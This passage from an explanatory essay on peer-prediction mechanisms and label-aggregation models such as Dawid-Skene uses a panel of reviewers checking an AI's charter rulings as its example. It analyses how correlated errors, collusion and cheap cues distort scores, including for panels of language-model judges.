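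Liu, Wang and Chen tested their scores on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that the scores tracked people's true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did. All those forecasts had outcomes to check against. The correction also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, so it can't remove a mistake the whole panel shares.

### Swapped answers

If everyone on the panel writes F for D and D for F, their reports match just as often as before, whether they cover the same ruling or different ones. Agreement minus accidental agreement, mutual information and the determinant therefore all give the same scores as they would for honest reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider such a swap unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that it takes coordination and benefits nobody. It is much less tempting than always writing F, because reviewers still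 have to read the files.

Under the determinant mechanism, though, one reviewer can swap on her own and lose nothing. She might do so by misreading the form. An organiser who knows that most rulings are faithful would notice a reviewer who reports D on 74% of them, but if about half of the rulings departed, the swap would barely change her share of D reports. Statistical models that infer the truth from reports have a similar ambiguity, known as label switching.

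*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) shows that the problem goes beyond these particular payment rules. For a reviewer whose colleagues are honest, a mechanism can make honesty strictly better than every alternative only if the organiser knows enough in advance to work out which of her answers is which when their names are hidden. The organiser would have to do this from how often each answer occurs and which of her colleagues' answers it goes with.

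Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule passes this test because it assumes that reviewers are usually right, so the answer that tends to accompany a colleague's D must be D. The determinant mechanism doesn't assume this, so it can also reward two reviewers whose views are reliably opposed. For the same reason, it can't distinguish an honest reviewer with opposing views from one who has swapped her answers.

### When cases or strategies differ

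All these methods assume that the cases look alike before anyone reads them. Suppose half the stack is routine disputes and half is hard ones, and reviewers can tell them apart from the cover page. An honest colleague reports D on 33% of the whole stack. A reviewer who perceives D in a routine dispute thinks there is only a 27% chance that her colleague will agree. Because 27% is below 33%, she expects a higher score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if she writes F. The organiser could score the two kinds separately, but each stack would then be smaller, and disputes over a charter may be harder to sort than photographs.

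Reviewers must also treat the cases alike. If two of them agree to write F on odd-numbered rulings and D on even-numbered ones, they match on every shared ruling but on only about half of the unrelated pairs. They earn about 0.5 points a case under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.065 for honest work. Giving each reviewer the rulings in a different random order prevents this. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with random ordering, varying one's strategy from case to case has no advantage over using the same mixture throughout for rules like theirs. However, two reviewers could still coordinate by sorting the files by date.

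Kong's proof for the determinant mechanism assumes that reviewers use the same strategy on every case. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examines what happens when they can look through the whole batch before answering. Honesty is still a best reply when each colleague uses the same strategy on every case, so it remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer a best reply to every strategy they might use. Two reviewers who always answer F, D, F, D earn a full point for four cases without reading anything. Honesty earns a quarter of a point in Frongillo's example, where honest reviewers always agree and give each answer half the time, and 0.0042 on the panel.

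*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that even the equilibrium can fail if reviewers perceive more than they can report. Suppose a reviewer has two rulings in a batch and thinks both depart, one clearly and one only slightly. If she honestly writes D twice, the determinant for that batch is zero whatever her colleague reports. If she writes F for the milder departure, she can expect a positive determinant, because her colleague is more likely to have written F for that ruling than for the other. When the same is true of the other batch, she earns more by grading the rulings relative to each other than by reporting what she found.

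## Inferring the truth and each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of reports

The payment rules in the last section set each reviewer's pay by comparing two reviewers' reports across many rulings. An organiser can use the same comparisons to estimate which rulings are faithful and how often each reviewer is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both at once, with no answer key.

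Dawid and Skene wanted to measure each doctor's pattern of errors without knowing any patient's correct rating. Doctors who assess the same patient often disagree, and the record doesn't show who was right. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes the original data, in which five anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale. A cautious anaesthetist might habitually rate patients as less healthy than they were, and a careless one might make errors in both directions.

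### Hidden classes and error tables

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every case belongs to a true class that nobody observes. Each rater has a table of error rates, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible report. A panel reviewer's table might look like this:

| | Reports F | Reports D |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling is faithful | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ruling departs | 0.40 | 0.60 |

This reviewer rarely raises a false alarm but misses 40% of departures. A single accuracy figure would hide that difference.

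The model also assumes conditional independence, so the probability of a set of reports on one ruling is a product of table entries. Since nobody knows the true class, the model adds up the products for each class it could be. The likelihood of all the reports is

likelihood = Πᵢ Σₖ *π*ₖ Πⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ),

where *π*ₖ is the share of rulings in class *k*, *y*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s report on ruling *i*, and *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*) is the entry in her table for reporting *y* when the true class is *k*. The organiser looks for the shares and tables that make this number as large as possible.

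That would be easy if the classes were known, because the organiser could count each reviewer's mistakes. And if the tables were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two easy problems:

1. Guess the class of every ruling, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out the share of faithful rulings and each reviewer's error table.
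3. Use the tables to calculate the probability that each ruling is faithful.
4. Estimate the shares and tables again, counting a ruling with a 0.7 probability of being faithful as 0.7 of a faithful ruling and 0.3 of a departing one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The likelihood never decreases from one round to the next. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can converge to a local maximum, so trying several starting points is sensible.

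### Twenty rulings by hand

Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol review 20 difficult rulings. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that swapping F and D leaves the pattern of reports unchanged, so half the rulings are faithful and each reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds.

| Pattern of reports | Rulings |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 |
| Ann disagrees with the other two | 2 |
| Beth disagrees with the other two | 4 |
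| Carol disagrees with the other two | 4 |

The first estimates of accuracy assume that the majority is always right, which makes Ann right on 18 of the 20 rulings (90%) and Beth and Carol each right on 16 (80%).

When Ann disagrees with both Beth and Carol on a ruling, the probability that she is right and they are wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, and the probability that she is wrong and they are right is proportional to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. So Ann has a 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 36% chance of being right. The same calculation gives the majority a 90% chance of being right when Beth or Carol is alone, and a 99.3% chance when all three agree.

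The organiser then re-estimates each reviewer's accuracy. Beth's expected number of correct reports is 9.93 from the unanimous rulings, 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 from those where Ann disagrees with the other two, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 from those where Beth does, and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from those where Carol does. The total is 15.2 out of 20, or 76%, slightly below the previous estimate. Carol's new estimate is also 76%, and Ann's is 89%.

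| | Ann's accuracy | Beth's and Carol's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the starting point | 90.0% | 80.0% | 36% |
| After one re-estimate | 89.3% | 76.1% | 45% |
| After two | 89.6% | 74.9% | 49% |
| After three | 90.1% | 74.4% | 52% |
| Final | 94.7% | 72.4% | 72% |

After the third re-estimate, the model's answer matches Ann's report even when the other two disagree with her. In the final solution, her vote has three times the weight of Beth's. This is because Beth and Carol each agree with Ann more often than with each other, as expected if Ann is usually right and the other two make separate mistakes.

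Twenty rulings are too few to rely on. If Ann had dissented alone on four rulings instead of two, and the panel had been unanimous on eight instead of ten, all three reviewers would have looked equally accurate and the model's answer would have matched the majority's every time.

### Why three reviewers can be enough

It may seem suspicious that three people's reports can reveal how accurate each of them is. In the example, the estimates come from how often each pair agrees. If two reviewers have accuracies *a* and *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

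2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Ann agrees with Beth on 70% of rulings and with Carol on 70%, while Beth and Carol agree on 60%. The three products are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.8 for Ann, so her accuracy is 94.7%. With only two reviewers, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

When reviewers can make the two kinds of error at different rates, three reviewers have six unknown error rates, and the share of faithful rulings is a seventh unknown. The eight possible patterns of three reports give seven independent frequencies. Having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. However, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal to show that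 three conditionally independent reports are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. The paper extends the result to larger groups by sorting the reports into three bundles that are independent of one another given the class.

The exceptions to "almost all" matter in practice. If Carol decides by tossing a coin, she agrees with each of the others half the time, so her two equations become 0 = 0 and the organiser cannot separate Ann's accuracy from Beth's. If Carol is instead very careless, the organiser would need a huge number of rulings to separate them.

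Label switching is a problem here too. Taking the negative square root of 0.8 gives a second solution, in which Ann is right 5.3% of the time and Beth and Carol are each right 27.6% of the time. This solution swaps faithful and departing rulings but predicts exactly the same reports.

The organiser has to exclude that solution by assuming that reviewers are mostly better than chance. Starting the algorithm from a majority vote builds in this assumption. Pullin and colleagues' software instead uses a weak prior that raters are right 60% of the time, with the weight of about eight imaginary earlier ratings. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid-Skene to panels of language models, chooses the labelling that agrees better with majority votes. It mainly uses the model to rank verdicts by uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the choice of labelling.

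Being better than chance is more demanding than being right more than half the time. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, set out the weight that each vote should get under conditional independence:

weight = ln [*αβ* / ((1 − *α*)(1 − *β*))],

where *α* and *β* are the reviewer's accuracies on the two classes. The weight is positive only if *α* + *β* is greater than 1. On a panel where 90% of rulings are faithful, a reviewer who always writes F is right 90% of the time, but her two accuracies are 1 and 0, so her vote should count for nothing.

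With fewer than three raters, the organiser needs outside information. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language models to classify code comments, so it set the initial error tables using 400 human labels.

### Three reviewers with one source

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail on a real panel. Suppose five reviewers judge 100 rulings, half of which are faithful to the charter. Three of the reviewers rely on the same commentary on the charter, so they always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The other two read the charter itself. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of the commentary's errors.

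The three always form a majority, so the first guess at the classes is the commentary's answer on every ruling. Measured against that guess, the three have made no mistakes. An independent reviewer agrees with them on the 56 rulings where both sides are right and the 6 where both are wrong.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three who share the commentary | 70% | 100% |
| Two who work independently | 80% | 62% |

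The algorithm stops there. It has estimated that the three reviewers never err, so the other two reviewers' reports cannot change any verdict. A different starting point is unlikely to help, because the model can fit three reviewers who never disagree only by treating their shared answer as the truth.

The independent reviewers both contradict the commentary on about 22 rulings, and they are right on about 19 of them. If the organiser counted the three as one vote, the panel would be right on 86% of rulings instead of 70%.

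*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports the same failure with real language models. Thirteen agents built on five base models answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Six agents were versions of one weak model, Llama 3.2, and got 43% to 49% of the questions right. Four were versions of Qwen 2.5 and got 76% to 83% right.

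A majority vote got 62.4% of questions right, and Dawid-Skene got only 50.0%. Dawid-Skene's answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions. It also tended to rank the more accurate agents lower, with a correlation of −0.62 between estimated and true accuracy rankings. The same software beat a majority vote by 99.2% to 97.8% on simulated agents that made independent errors, so its poor result here was caused by the agents' shared errors.

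### Hard cases and fine scales

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they share no sources and never talk. Suppose half the rulings are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Each reviewer averages 80%, but their mistakes cluster on the hard rulings. If half the rulings are faithful, a model that uses 80% accuracy for every ruling gives a 98.5% chance that three unanimous reviewers are right, but on a hard ruling the true chance is 86.5%.

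One remedy is to estimate each case's difficulty as well as each rater's ability, as the 2009 model GLAD does. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds how sharply each case separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to get right by guessing. The paper calls what its model infers "consensus categories".

Fine scales cause a different problem. A five-point scale gives each Dawid-Skene table 25 entries, of which 20 are free to vary, and a few hundred cases may provide very little evidence about each. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses the fact that the grades are in order. The model gives each case a hidden quality *q*, and the probability that a judge awards grade *k* or higher is

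1 / (1 + e^−(*rq* − *t*ₖ)),

where *r* is the judge's reliability and *t*ₖ is that judge's threshold for grade *k*. A judge who grades at random has an *r* near zero, and a lenient one has low thresholds. On a five-point scale each judge needs only five numbers, one reliability and four thresholds.

Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many cases to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. On three benchmarks with human ratings, AGORA's scores correlated better with those ratings than the scores from other combining methods did. AGORA estimates each judge's reliability separately for each quality, because the best judge of coherence may be one of the worst judges of relevance. A legal panel might need the same separation, since a reviewer who is good at spotting misquoted clauses may be poor at weighing precedents. AGORA still assumes that judges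 make independent errors when rating the same quality.

### Modelling what judges share

The simplest correction for shared errors is to discount copies. Berti-Equille divided each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same base model, so the six Llama agents together counted as one. This raised accuracy on the 160 questions from 62.4% under majority vote to 71.6%. The gain was smaller on a set of 10,000 questions, from 67.4% to 70.7%. Grouping agents by how often they agreed worked about as well on the smaller set, which would help an organiser who doesn't know what the agents have in common.

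Looking for shared mistakes did much worse than looking for agreement, because the method identifies mistakes by comparing reports with its own current estimate of the right answer. When the copies dominate the vote, they also determine that estimate, so the method counts their shared mistakes as correct answers.

Discounting also throws away votes that may be right. Berti-Equille tried it on many smaller groups drawn at random from the 13 agents. On MMLU, it beat a majority vote in 98% of the groups whose largest family was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of the groups whose largest family was the most accurate. Neither of two statistics that need no answer key distinguished these cases. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy, better than any way of combining the agents' answers.

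Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence directly. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another:

P(votes | class) ∝ exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ).

Here *v*ⱼ is judge *j*'s vote, 0 or 1, and *h*ⱼ is that judge's tendency to vote 1. A positive *W*ⱼₖ makes it more likely that judges *j* and *k* both vote 1. If the *W*s are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. If the *W*s differ between classes, agreement among judges is also evidence about the class. For instance, judges might all fall for the same trick in toxic comments but share no such error on harmless ones.

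Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges in which the correct probability of class 1 is 4%. A model that assumes independence gives 97%, even when it uses each judge's exact error rates. The example is rather artificial because two of the judges usually vote for the wrong class. But the researchers also prove that the problem can arise when every judge is better than chance, and that adding more judges doesn't always fix it.

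In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. Their method uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors, one of which should be quality. They tested it on 12 benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small language models. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors the method set aside as a distraction had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

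The table compares the accuracy of these methods on six tasks. The middle column shows Dawid-Skene or, for Balasubramanian and colleagues, a weighted vote based on the same independence assumption.

| Task | Majority vote | Independence assumed | Dependence modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Berti-Equille) | 62.4% | 50.0% | 71.6% |
| Choosing the better answer, PKU-Better (Zhao and colleagues) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
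| Toxic comments, CivilComments (Zhao and colleagues) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Relevance of a passage (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxic comments, Jigsaw (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of summaries (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Assuming independence sometimes improves the results and sometimes makes them much worse. Dawid-Skene, which makes this assumption, beat a majority vote on three of Zhao and colleagues' six classification and preference tasks and did worse on the other three.

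The last column makes the newer methods look somewhat safer than they are. CARE comes in two versions, and the table shows the better one for each task. On another task, using preferences from Reddit, one version got 69.5% right and the other got 54.3%, well below the 62.6% from majority vote. An organiser without an answer key couldn't have known which to use. When Berti-Equille ran one version of CARE on the 13 agents, it got 58.0%, also below majority vote.

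CARE has its own form of label switching, because you can't tell from the calculation which hidden factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains the most shared variation among the judges. If the charter commentary influenced reviewers more than the charter did, this rule would select the commentary. When the default looks doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings instead.

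The gains can also be small when the models are strong and come from different developers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of four such models from how often they agreed, then weighted their votes accordingly. This raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on a set of human preferences, from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% in predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. The best single model scored higher on MMLU, at 91.0%, but identifying it requires knowing the correct answers.

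### What the hidden class is in an interpretive question

For all these benchmarks, the researchers afterwards checked the results against an answer key. The legal panel has no answer key, and it may not be clear what the model is estimating. Pullin and colleagues aim to recover each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

Mathematically, the hidden class is any division of the rulings into groups within which knowing one reviewer's report doesn't help predict another's. Faithfulness to the charter could produce such a division, but so could a popular theory of interpretation. Suppose three reviewers think that the charter's words govern and two think that the drafters' intentions do. All five apply their theories perfectly, and the theories give different answers on 20 of 100 rulings. Starting from a majority vote, the model estimates that the first three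 are 100% accurate and the other two 80%. If one of the first three switched to the other theory, the scores for the two theories would be reversed.

The reports would look the same if the three reviewers had made the same 20 mistakes, so the model cannot show which theory is right. Asking separate questions about words and intentions would make each hidden class's meaning clearer, but someone would still have to decide whether words or intentions determine faithfulness.

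### Paying reviewers for their estimated accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method describes how people reported when their reports didn't affect their scores. Reviewers may behave differently once they know the organiser is using these estimates to decide whom to pay or keep on the panel.

In a large, honest panel where 90% of rulings are faithful and reviewers are right 80% of the time, the model would infer nearly every class correctly. It would estimate an honest reviewer's accuracy at 80% and that of a reviewer who always wrote F at 90%.

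The organiser can fix this particular problem by adding the reviewer's accuracy on faithful rulings to her accuracy on departing ones and subtracting 1. An honest reviewer then scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and one who always writes F scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But if the whole panel agrees to write D when a file number ends in 7 and F otherwise, the hidden classes inferred by the model will match the reports perfectly. Everyone will score 1, and the panel will seem to have found departures in a plausible 10% of cases.

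Reviewers can be drawn away from honest work even without conspiring. In the example with the shared commentary, an independent reviewer who reads the charter carefully has an estimated accuracy of 62%. If she copied the commentary's answers instead, her estimated accuracy would rise to 100%, while her true accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

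## Why honest agreement can still be wrong

Reviewers don't have to copy a commentary for their panel to go wrong. They may all read every file and report exactly what they concluded, yet share a mistake that no comparison of their reports could reveal. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The mechanism calculates every score from the reports alone.
2. Two different situations can produce the same pattern of reports.
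3. The correct answers differ between the two situations.
4. The mechanism therefore gives the same scores in both, and the scores cannot show which answers are correct.

Suppose two associations have charters with identical wording. Each has a panel that learned to read its charter from a manual, and both manuals define a "hearing" as a meeting in person. The drafters of one charter meant only that, but the drafters of the other also meant to allow an exchange of letters, and no record of this survives. If correctness depends on what the drafters meant, the first panel is sound and the second is misled. When the AI rules that letters are enough, honest reviewers on both panels report D, but only the sound panel is right.

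Suppose also that 10% of rulings depart from the manual, and that each reviewer applies the manual correctly 80% of the time. The misled panel's manual gives the wrong answer on 15% of rulings.

| | Sound panel | Misled panel |
|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers' reports match | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement minus accidental agreement | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Accuracy that Dawid-Skene would estimate | 80% | 80% |
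| Reviewer's true accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| True accuracy of a very large panel | Nearly 100% | About 85% |

Adding reviewers who learned from the same manual brings the misled panel's verdicts closer to the manual, so the panel's accuracy never rises much above 85%. Asking reviewers to predict their colleagues' verdicts doesn't help either, because reviewers on the two panels have learned the same things and so make the same predictions.

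In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) make a similar argument about algorithms that judge workers by how well they agree. In their model, some workers know something about the right answer, but all workers share a "prejudice", an answer they can converge on that is unrelated to the truth. For example, people translating a foreign word may pick a similar-sounding word in their own language. A bilingual worker who knows better may give the same translation to avoid looking incompetent.

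Della Penna and Reid's proof compares a crowd of informed, truthful workers with a crowd whose reported prejudice happens to produce the same distribution of answers. An algorithm must trust both crowds or distrust both, so it is wrong about one of them. Some workers in the proof hide what they know, and better incentives might persuade them to reveal it, but the misled panel is already reporting what it believes.

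### Adding evidence beyond the reports

The first premise is true by definition for most of these mechanisms. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), for instance, defines a mechanism for several tasks as a function whose only input is two people's answers and whose output is two payments.

An organiser could also require anyone who reports D to quote the clause that the ruling violates, and then check the quotation against the charter. This would expose a reviewer who invented a clause, but the score would then depend on the charter as well as the reports. If she only checked whether reviewers had cited the same clause, the citations would just be part of the reports, and everyone on the misled panel could cite the same page of the manual.

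A few trusted answers would also help. Della Penna and Reid show that a small number can be enough to identify the workers who report the prejudice, if the workers' tasks overlap. On the misled panel, those answers would have to come from someone who hadn't learned from the manual.

Della Penna and Reid add that an algorithm could succeed without trusted answers if it were given the prejudice. But they define a prejudice as uninformative, so anyone who reports it must be unreliable. An organiser with a copy of the manual would find that both panels follow it, but she would still need to know whether it was right.

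### Reviewers with different sources

Asking better questions can distinguish some situations that would otherwise look alike. The two imaginary questions about state capitals had the same votes and confidence but opposite answers, and only people's predictions of how others would vote distinguished them. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone never identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational respondents.

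*Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) applies the surprisingly popular rule to a biased panel, in an example based on a real debate between Harvard students and prison inmates. Each of three imaginary judges favours the inmates 90% of the time when the inmates are better, but favours Harvard only 40% of the time when Harvard is better. If each team is equally likely to be better, a majority vote picks the right team about two thirds of the time. Choosing the surprisingly popular team raises this to about three quarters.

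The improvement is possible because the judges are still more likely to favour Harvard when Harvard is better. If they favoured the inmates 90% of the time regardless, their votes and predictions would contain no information about which team had won. Riley also finds that the improvement disappears if all the judges want their own side to win. Each then predicts that everyone else will disagree with her, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

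The misled panel needs reviewers who learned about the charter from another source, such as the drafters' letters. Suppose the manual and the letters each give the right answer on 85% of rulings, and their errors are independent. When the two sources agree, their answer is right 97% of the time.

But an organiser can't tell from the reports whether the sources are independent. If the two groups agreed on 95% of rulings, both sources might be very accurate, or the manual's author might have copied an error from the letters. The organiser would have to investigate where the manual came from. The misled panel's reports could pass a statistical test of conditional independence, because its reviewers' slips are unrelated once the manual's answer is fixed.

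*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) assumes that people's signals are independent given the true answer, and uses this to connect peer prediction rewards with forecasters' accuracy. Where that assumption is reasonable and people are usually right, agreement can be strong evidence of correctness. But the organiser needs a reason from outside the reports to believe the assumption.

### If competent readers settle the meaning

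Some people would reject the third premise because they think a legal text means whatever competent readers take it to mean. If all competent readers take a "hearing" to be a meeting in person, then that is what the charter requires, even if its drafters had something else in mind. The misled panel would then be right, if it was typical of competent readers. This view has some appeal, since words get their meaning from how people use them, and people can hardly follow a rule whose meaning none of them could discover.

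The main difficulty with this view is that it leaves little room for a whole profession to be mistaken. Lawyers sometimes argue that everyone has been misreading a provision for years, and courts sometimes agree. If acceptance determined a provision's meaning, a lawyer who made this argument would be wrong until she had persuaded enough people.

A defender could reply that competent readers also accept methods of interpretation, and that a popular reading is wrong if those methods don't support it. But correctness would then depend on applying the methods properly, and a whole panel could misapply them in the same way.

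### Two schools on one panel

A panel with two schools of interpretation is less likely to share a single mistake, but it can be harder to give its members an incentive to report honestly, because both the original peer-prediction method and the Bayesian truth serum assume a common prior. Lehmann notes that this assumption is easy to check with the serum, but found no study that reported checking it. Public datasets show that people often start from very different beliefs.

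Suppose half the reviewers think the charter's wording governs and half think the drafters' intentions do. The wording school expects 10% of rulings to depart. The intentions school thinks the AI reads too literally and expects 64% to depart. For simplicity, suppose everyone knows about this difference and believes that reviewers from both schools perceive rulings correctly 80% of the time.

A wording reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the ruling departs, and raises her estimate to 31% after perceiving D. An intentions reviewer starts at 64% and lowers hers to the same 31% after perceiving F. Both now think a colleague has a 0.385 chance of reporting D. Because they have the same beliefs about everything that affects their pay, the same report is best for both, even though one perceived D and the other perceived F.

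The table shows each reviewer's best report if her colleagues report honestly. The peer-prediction column uses the logarithmic payments that made honest reporting the best strategy when everyone expected 10% of rulings to depart. The truth serum column assumes a large panel.

| Reviewer | Chance that a colleague reports D | Best report under peer prediction | Best report under the truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
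| Wording school, perceives F | 0.216 | F | F |
| Wording school, perceives D | 0.385 | D | **F** |
| Intentions school, perceives F | 0.385 | **D** | F |
| Intentions school, perceives D | 0.726 | D | D |

The bold entries are misreports. Under peer prediction, reviewers from the intentions school do best by always writing D. Under the serum, reviewers from the wording school do best by always writing F, because one who perceives D expects an information score of −0.08 for writing F and −0.17 for writing D. If everyone shared the wording school's prior, both mechanisms would reward honesty.

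*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) uses this kind of coincidence to give another proof that payments based on answers alone can't reward honesty for every prior. Asking the two reviewers for predictions after they have read the file doesn't solve the problem here, since they would make the same prediction.

### Repairs and their limits

Witkowski and Parkes ask for a prediction both before and after reading, which distinguishes the two reviewers, though only when there are two possible answers. The wording reviewer's estimate of the chance that her colleague will report D rises from 0.26 to 0.385, while the intentions reviewer's falls from 0.584 to 0.385.

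Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works in this example too, because its cut-off is each reviewer's own estimate of how often her colleague reports D. The wording reviewer reports D because 0.385 is above her cut-off of 0.26, and the intentions reviewer reports F because 0.385 is below her cut-off of 0.584.

This repair can fail if the schools reach different answers. Suppose each school applies its theory perfectly to a set of contested rulings and finds departures in half of them, but the schools disagree on 70% of the rulings. An honest reviewer then gets a positive average score only if more than about 29% of her colleagues belong to her school. If fewer do, she would score higher by reporting the opposite of what she concluded.

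Faltings and colleagues point out that different priors don't matter under simple output agreement if each person thinks her colleague is most likely to give the same answer as she does. People counting the customers in the same restaurant may think this, but the wording reviewer who perceives D doesn't.

Their Peer Truth Serum requires less than full honesty. The organiser publishes each answer's share of the reports so far and pays more for a match on an answer with a small share. If the published shares are badly wrong, people may misreport, but only by choosing underrepresented answers, which moves the shares in the right direction. Faltings and colleagues call this "helpful" reporting. In practice, everyone may give the same underrepresented answer without looking at anything until the shares improve. The method lets people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but they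 must start with a common prior, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two schools.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, rely on numbers instead. Their mechanism rewards a participant when her answer helps separate "experts" predict another participant's answer. They prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium despite different priors if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

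(16(*I* + *L*) / *ε*) × ln((*I* + *L*) / *ε* + *A* / *δ*).

Here *I* measures how strongly one person's answer can change the probability of another's, and *L* measures how far priors differ. *A* is the number of possible answers, *ε* is the most anyone could gain by lying, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails.

For the two schools, *I* is about 0.42 and *L* about 0.81. The formula requires about 10,000 reviewers and 10,000 experts to limit the gain from lying to 0.01 points with 95% probability. Even 0.01 points is a lot, because honest reviewers would expect to earn only about 0.01 to 0.06 points. A smaller panel might also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also requires the participants' and experts' priors to come from the same population, so an organiser couldn't use experts from only one school.

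Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly, the organiser would still have to choose between the schools.

### What each mechanism rewards

The table below describes each mechanism's most informative equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen proved that uninformative equilibria are hard to avoid, and these may pay reviewers as much or more. Dawid-Skene is a statistical model rather than a payment rule, so its row assumes that the organiser pays reviewers for their estimated accuracy.

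| Mechanism | What it rewards | Extra assumption needed for the next step up |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Agreement, based on common knowledge | For honesty: each reviewer thinks her own answer is her colleague's most likely answer |
| Dawid-Skene accuracy estimates | Agreement with the answers the model infers | For honesty: reviewers report what they conclude even when copying would pay more |
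| Peer prediction with known probabilities | Honesty, given a common prior | For correctness: reviewers are usually right and don't share errors |
| Predictions before and after reading | Honesty, even with different priors | For correctness: reviewers are usually right and don't share errors |
| Bayesian truth serum | Honesty, in a large panel with a common prior | For correctness: reviewers' shared beliefs about how signals depend on the truth are accurate |
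| Agreement minus accidental agreement | Honesty, if cases are alike and colleagues' signals are positively related | For correctness: errors are independent given the right answer, not just given a shared manual's answer |
| Determinant mechanism | Honesty, or a consistent swap of the answers | For correctness: the organiser knows which label is which, and reviewers don't share errors |
| Proper scoring rule with an answer key | Honesty and correctness | None, if the key is right |

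## Cheap shared cues and the value of a few trusted checks

The misled panel read its files, but a reviewer who wants to save time can see how long a ruling is, or which side won, without reading it. Her colleagues can see the same cue, so they can all base their reports on it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that such cues undermine mechanisms designed to make honest work the most profitable choice. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can judge formatting and grammar at a glance without following the argument.

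### When the cue pays better

In Gao and colleagues' model, each reviewer can get two signals about a case. One takes effort to get and depends on the quality the organiser asked about. The other takes no effort, looks the same to everyone, and is unrelated to that quality.

Suppose every dispute is between a member and the association, each side wins half the time, and which side wins is unrelated to whether the ruling is faithful. If reviewers write D whenever the member wins, two reviewers' reports always match when they judge the same ruling and match half the time when they judge unrelated ones. The table shows what reviewers earn by using this cue and two others under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts accidental agreement.

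| What reviewers base their reports on | Matches on the same ruling | Matches on unrelated rulings | Points per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Which side won | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Whether the ruling is among the longest 26% | 100% | 61.5% | 0.385 |
| Whether the writing seems polished (half do, and each reviewer misjudges 10%) | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |

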